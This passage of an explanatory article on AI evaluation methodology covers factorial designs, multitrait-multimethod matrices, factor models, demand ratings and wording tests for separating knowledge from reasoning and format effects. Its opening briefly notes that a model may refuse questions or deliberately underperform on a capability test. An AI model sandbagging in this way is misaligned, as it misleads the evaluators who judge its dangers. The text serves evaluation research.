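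The low score has to come from a test that elicits what the model knows. A model that refused the questions or underperformed on purpose may still have the knowledge, and a model with a search tool may not need to store it. The questions also have to cover what the project requires. Zhang and colleagues add that tests based on single question-and-answer exchanges could miss what a person achieves by working with several models for hours. In their study, the assisted novices often did worse than the models alone, but a more skilful user might do better than either.

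A high score removes this argument for safety but doesn't show that the danger is real. The developer can then run trials with people, or add safeguards without waiting for proof. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with novices showed a notable benefit in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter protections. They also note that earlier trials of this kind had only about 8 to 10 participants. Trials this small can't give a precise estimate of the benefit, but a developer may reasonably act on a rough estimate when the possible harm is very large.

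Better tests of the model can close part of the gap between knowledge tests and practical tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data, because tests built on figures chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of daily laboratory work. A low score on this benchmark would be better evidence that a model can't help with a failed experiment than a low score on textbook questions. A high score still wouldn't show whether a novice could describe the failure to the model and carry out the repair.

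## How can an evaluation separate the three?

Style control, matched problem pairs and equal practice before testing are each meant to remove one influence from a score. Influences can also act together, which a tester will miss by removing only one at a time. A factorial design tests every combination of conditions, preferably on the same questions.

### Varying the facts and the format together

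Suppose a model answers 100 questions under four conditions, with or without the relevant facts in the prompt and in a strict or a free format:

| | Strict format | Free format |
|---|---|---|
| No facts supplied | 50% | 58% |
| Facts supplied | 62% | 80% |

Supplying the facts raises the score by 12 points in the strict format and 22 in the free one. Allowing a free format raises it by 8 points without the facts and 18 with them. No single share of the score can therefore be attributed to knowledge. Making both changes raises the score by 30 points, which is 10 more than the sum of the separate gains of 12 and 8. Statisticians call this extra gain an interaction.

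Some interaction would appear even if the two obstacles were independent. Supplying the facts multiplies the success rate by 1.24, and allowing a free format multiplies it by 1.16, so removing both obstacles would give a score of about 72% if they were independent. The model scores 80%, perhaps because it has to write out how the facts apply and the strict format leaves no room for that.

Results for individual questions show more than the averages do. If neither change ever makes a right answer wrong, at least 10 of the 100 questions need both the facts and the free format. But if five questions can be fixed by either change alone, then 15 questions need only one change and another 15 need both.

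A tester who wants a single figure for each cause can average its effect over the two possible orders of the changes. Supplying the facts adds 12 points if done first and 22 if done second, an average of 17, and changing the format adds an average of 13. This is the two-cause case of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. The average can mislead a developer whose software accepts only the strict format, because supplying the facts will then add 12 points, not 17.

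With both changes, the model still fails 20% of the questions, and neither cause explains those failures. They could come from poor reasoning, refusals or mistakes in the answer key, so it would be wrong to attribute them all to a lack of capability.

The design works only if each change affects one thing. A list of facts may reveal part of the answer, as some of DeepSeek-R1's "knowledge ingredients" did, and a free format may give the model room to reason as well as a choice of layout. The tester also needs enough questions. With a different set of 100 questions in each condition, the interaction would have a standard error of about 9 points, nearly as large as the interaction itself. Using the same questions in every condition can reduce this error considerably. The number of conditions doubles with each added two-setting factor, so ten such factors would require 1,024 conditions.

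### Testing each trait in several formats

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether tests measure separate traits without changing anything about the people who take them. The tester measures each trait in several formats and puts the correlations between all the scores into a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Here is an invented matrix for a group of language models:

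| | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, written | Reasoning, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.90 | | | |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 0.40 | 0.90 | | |
| Knowledge, written | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.90 | |
| Reasoning, written | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

The values of 0.90 are correlations between repeated runs of the same test. Scores for the same trait correlate well across formats (0.75 and 0.70), while scores for different traits correlate much less, even in the same format (0.40 and 0.45). Testers hope for this pattern. If the correlations for the same trait were 0.40 and those for the same format 0.75, the tests would mostly be measuring how well a model handles each format.

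Even a good matrix is limited evidence. *EviDial* (2026), a study of depression assessment, treats nine symptoms as traits and five protocols as methods. Judgements of whether a symptom could be assessed correlated at 0.738 on average for the same symptom under different protocols, and at 0.309 for different symptoms under the same protocol. *EviDial* cautions that these figures don't independently confirm construct validity. All five protocols could, for instance, produce the same error about a symptom.

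Existing AI benchmarks do much worse on this kind of check. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them, keeping 48 benchmarks for the main analysis. Rankings on knowledge benchmarks often agreed as strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks as with rankings on other knowledge benchmarks.

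For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues also tested whether estimating a separate ability for each one predicted unseen answers to individual questions better than estimating one shared ability. They measured prediction by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Estimating separate abilities raised AUC by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested knowledge and the other reasoning, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The gain was 0.062 when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other whether they refuse harmless ones, so the method can detect a real difference.

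Desai and colleagues found that among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject (regression weights of 0.275 and 0.138). When they distinguished formats only by whether they used a model judge, the effect of subject disappeared. Campbell and Fiske's design requires testing every subject in every format, but no existing set of benchmarks allows this, so the regression may not have fully separated the effects of format and subject.

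The comparison can also show that a benchmark has the wrong label. A question from BBQ, a test of social bias, mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks.

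### When strong models are strong at everything

Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability. If the better models are better at everything, knowledge and reasoning scores will rise together even when the benchmarks measure different things. Latent-variable models try to recover the separate abilities from the scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Kearns gives the basic form of factor analysis as

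$$x = Lf + e$$

where *x* is a model's list of benchmark scores, *f* is a shorter list of hidden abilities (factors), *L* contains the weight of each ability on each benchmark, and *e* is whatever the abilities don't explain. Item response theory, with which Ríos-García and colleagues estimated knowledge and reasoning separately, can also put both abilities into one formula for a single question:

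$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_K\theta_K + a_R\theta_R - b)}}$$

Here *θ*<sub>K</sub> and *θ*<sub>R</sub> are the model's two abilities, *a*<sub>K</sub> and *a*<sub>R</sub> are their weights on the question, and *b* is its difficulty.

Suppose every model has equal amounts of the two abilities, so that *θ*<sub>K</sub> = *θ*<sub>R</sub> = *θ*. The formula then depends only on (*a*<sub>K</sub> + *a*<sub>R</sub>)*θ*. A question with weights of 0.9 on knowledge and 0.1 on reasoning produces the same answers as one with the weights reversed. This is the identification problem, and testing more models of the same kind does not solve it. If the abilities are very similar but not equal, the weights can be estimated only roughly. In an ordinary regression, a correlation of 0.95 between two predictors makes the variance of each weight about ten times as large as with no correlation.

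Real scores are close enough to this situation to make the three hard to separate. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Standard rules for choosing the number of factors supported only one. That factor closely followed release date, as expected if newer models had improved at most things together.

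Zhu also tested whether four "economic" benchmarks, based on paid professional work and tool use, measured anything distinct, and found that they formed no factor of their own. But when Zhu predicted scores on each of them from the other 11 benchmarks, three factors explained 80.8% of the variation, compared with 77.1% for a simple average. The three factors also predicted most of the other benchmarks better than the average did. With prediction methods based on decision trees, the average did better on the economic benchmarks, though these methods fitted the scores less well. The scores therefore probably contain more than one kind of information, but the analysis doesn't show whether any of it is knowledge or reasoning.

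The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. Zhu cites two earlier studies that used different models and benchmarks, one of which found three factors and the other eight. Adjusting for model size helps a little; Kearns found that it lowered the average correlation between benchmarks on another leaderboard from 0.64 to 0.48.

Some researchers also infer which abilities influence others. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* analyses more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks, controlling for each model's base model. It proposes that general problem-solving influences instruction-following, which in turn influences mathematical reasoning. But a model that ignores instructions may also lose marks in mathematics for giving its answer in the wrong form, which would produce a similar link even if instruction-following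 had no effect on reasoning. A developer could test the link by training a model only to follow instructions, then checking whether its mathematics improved under a grader that accepts answers in any form.

### Labelling the demands before testing

Evaluators can also decide what each question requires before looking at any scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 rating scales for this purpose. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more of either. A language model used the scales to rate the 16,108 questions in a test called ADeLe, from 0 for no demand to 5 or above. A question about where someone with a false belief will look for a marble might get a 4 for understanding other minds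 and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

One of the two remaining scales measures volume. If a model must get ten easy sums right to answer a question, small chances of error add up. ADeLe rates such a question as high in volume, so the failures don't make the arithmetic look difficult. A separate rating records how easily a model could guess the answer.

Testers can compare a model's success at different levels of demand to get an ability score on each scale. If a question needs level 4 of some ability and the model reaches only level 2, the tester can predict a failure and explain it. Across 15 models, knowledge scores depended mostly on model size, while logical and quantitative reasoning scores were higher in models trained to write a chain of thought. Differences like these help with the identification problem because they mean knowledge and reasoning don't always rise together.

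The approach needs accurate ratings and questions that require a lot of one thing and little of another. If a question rates 4 for both chemistry and logic, a wrong answer doesn't show which the model lacked. The ratings also describe what a question seems to require, but a model may answer it another way. Zhou and colleagues try to allow for memorised answers with a scale for how unusual a question is.

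Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, looked for the demands inside the model instead. They wrote out definitions of ten abilities and had a language model generate 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They then found the parameters that mattered most for each set of questions, set the top 1.024% of those in one type of layer to zero, and ran the damaged model on ordinary benchmarks. Their score for how much a benchmark depends on an ability is

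$$\text{impact} = \frac{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{damaged}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{chance}}}$$

where *P* is accuracy. An impact of 1 means that the damage removed everything the model had achieved above chance.

Removing the parameters for quantitative reasoning from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K score from 77.3% to 74.2%, a relative drop of only about 4%. Removing those for long-term knowledge had a larger effect, even though GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. This may mean that the benchmark mostly tests knowledge, but it is also possible that the model can do arithmetic without the removed parameters, or that the "knowledge" parameters also do other work. Ten human experts matched the generated questions to the intended abilities 92.2% of the time, which supports the labels on the questions but not those on the parameters. An evaluation could test the first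 explanation by giving the model without its "knowledge" parameters the few facts that GSM8K problems require, which should raise its score if it has lost knowledge.

### Do answers survive a change of wording?

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) requires a model to apply the same rule correctly across problems of many sizes and across equivalent wordings. The problems describe people standing in a line and ask whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. Each problem comes in two versions. One might state that Amy is in front of Bob, and the other that Bob is behind Amy, with the names and statements reordered.

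With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answered both versions correctly for 56.8% of the pairs, one version for 32.7% and neither for 10.5%. Its average accuracy was 73.1%, so if its errors on the two versions had been independent, it would have got both right for about 53% of the pairs. The actual share was only slightly higher, so success on one version was a weak predictor of success on the other.

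Some of this could be ordinary variation between runs, but wording clearly mattered too. Reordering the names and statements changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points, but when all the statements were also rewritten, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by another 9.1 points. Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" lowered its accuracy from 93.1% to 70.9% across all lengths. In the new wording it answered "yes" to 78% of the questions, although "yes" was correct for only half. Much of that drop may therefore come from a tendency to say yes.

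Reasoning greatly reduced these failures. For lines of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 scored 77.1% on the original wording with no reasoning and 99.9% with high reasoning effort. In a separate test with 2,048 people, scores with high effort were 94% on the original wording and 65% on the equivalent one. Jiang and Zhai note that this test also presented the problems differently, so length may not be the only cause.

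A model that answers consistently across different wordings may still not be reasoning in the way the tester intends. The person at the front of the line is never behind anyone, so a model can answer by finding a single statement about one of the two people, without following the whole chain. If its answers are inconsistent, the model could have misread the statements, lost track of them or drawn the wrong conclusion, and the test doesn't show which. Wording tests are most useful for finding out how widely a claim about an ability holds.

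### One set of answers, two diagnoses

Every method that infers abilities from scores relies on assumptions about how those abilities produce the scores. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a score is therefore an inference from a theory of capability, even when the tester never states the theory. A plain average, for example, treats every question as equally informative.

One study gave seven small open-weight models eight tasks, including recommending films and detecting sarcasm, and analysed the same answers under two theories of what the tasks required. The first theory assumed that film recommendation required social reasoning but left out knowledge of the world, so poor social reasoning was the only available explanation for bad recommendations. The second theory added world knowledge as a possible cause. The models' estimated social reasoning then rose markedly, because their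 better results on sarcasm suggested that the bad recommendations came from a lack of knowledge.

Those answers alone can't settle which theory is right, but describing the films in the prompt could help. If the recommendations improve, missing knowledge was probably part of the problem. If they don't, poor social reasoning becomes a more likely explanation, provided the descriptions contain what the model needs.

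Jo and Wilson propose that testers publish an Evaluation Card with their results. On it, testers state what a higher score should mean, which skills the tasks require, and which conditions they varied or held fixed. They also report whether their conclusions change under another plausible theory. A reader can then see that a low score for social reasoning depends on leaving out world knowledge, although the card can't establish that a theory is true.

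*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes a similar procedure for establishing validity. The researcher states the claim, lists the assumptions under which it would follow from the score, looks for evidence for and against them, and narrows the claim to fit the evidence. For example, the claim that missing facts lowered the model's score by 12 points in the strict format holds only if the added text helped solely by supplying those facts. If irrelevant text of the same length raises the score by 3 points, the tester should reduce the claim to about 9 points.

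### Is a good prediction enough?

Someone choosing a model may not care why it succeeds, as long as the test predicts how well it will do the job. Burden (2024) agrees in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that the purpose of evaluation is prediction. Zhu's results suggest that a simple average is often good enough, since it explained 77% of the variation in scores on the economic benchmarks.

But a prediction based on an overall score can fail when the conditions change. If a program solves 80% of the mazes in a test, its score will fall when the mazes get larger. Burden would rather know the largest maze the program can reliably solve, which doesn't depend on the mix of sizes in the test. Similarly, equal scores on the paracetamol question didn't show which model a drug manual would help. Zhou and colleagues report that predictions from their demand ratings were better than those of less interpretable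 methods, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

A buyer whose work closely resembles the test can therefore do without a diagnosis. A developer who plans to add a search tool, change the output format or train the model further needs one, because the benefit of each change depends on what caused the failures. The comparison has to match the claim:

| Claim | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
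| The model lacks the facts | The same questions with the facts and with irrelevant text of equal length |
| It stores a fact but fails to recall it | The same question with and without a passage that prompts the fact but doesn't state it |
| It can't combine facts | Short and long problems, with every fact and rule supplied |
| The format lowers its score | Free and required formats, with equal room to reason and a grader that can read both |
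| It declines to answer questions it could get right | Answers when it may abstain and when it must give its best guess |
| Readers prefer its style | The same content in two styles, assigned to readers at random |
| Post-training added an ability | The model before and after, with equal practice and with one and many attempts |
| Two benchmarks measure different traits | Both traits in several formats, on models whose strengths differ |
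| An ability doesn't depend on wording | Equivalent wordings, compared with repeated runs of one wording |
| The model will help people do a job | People doing the job with and without it |
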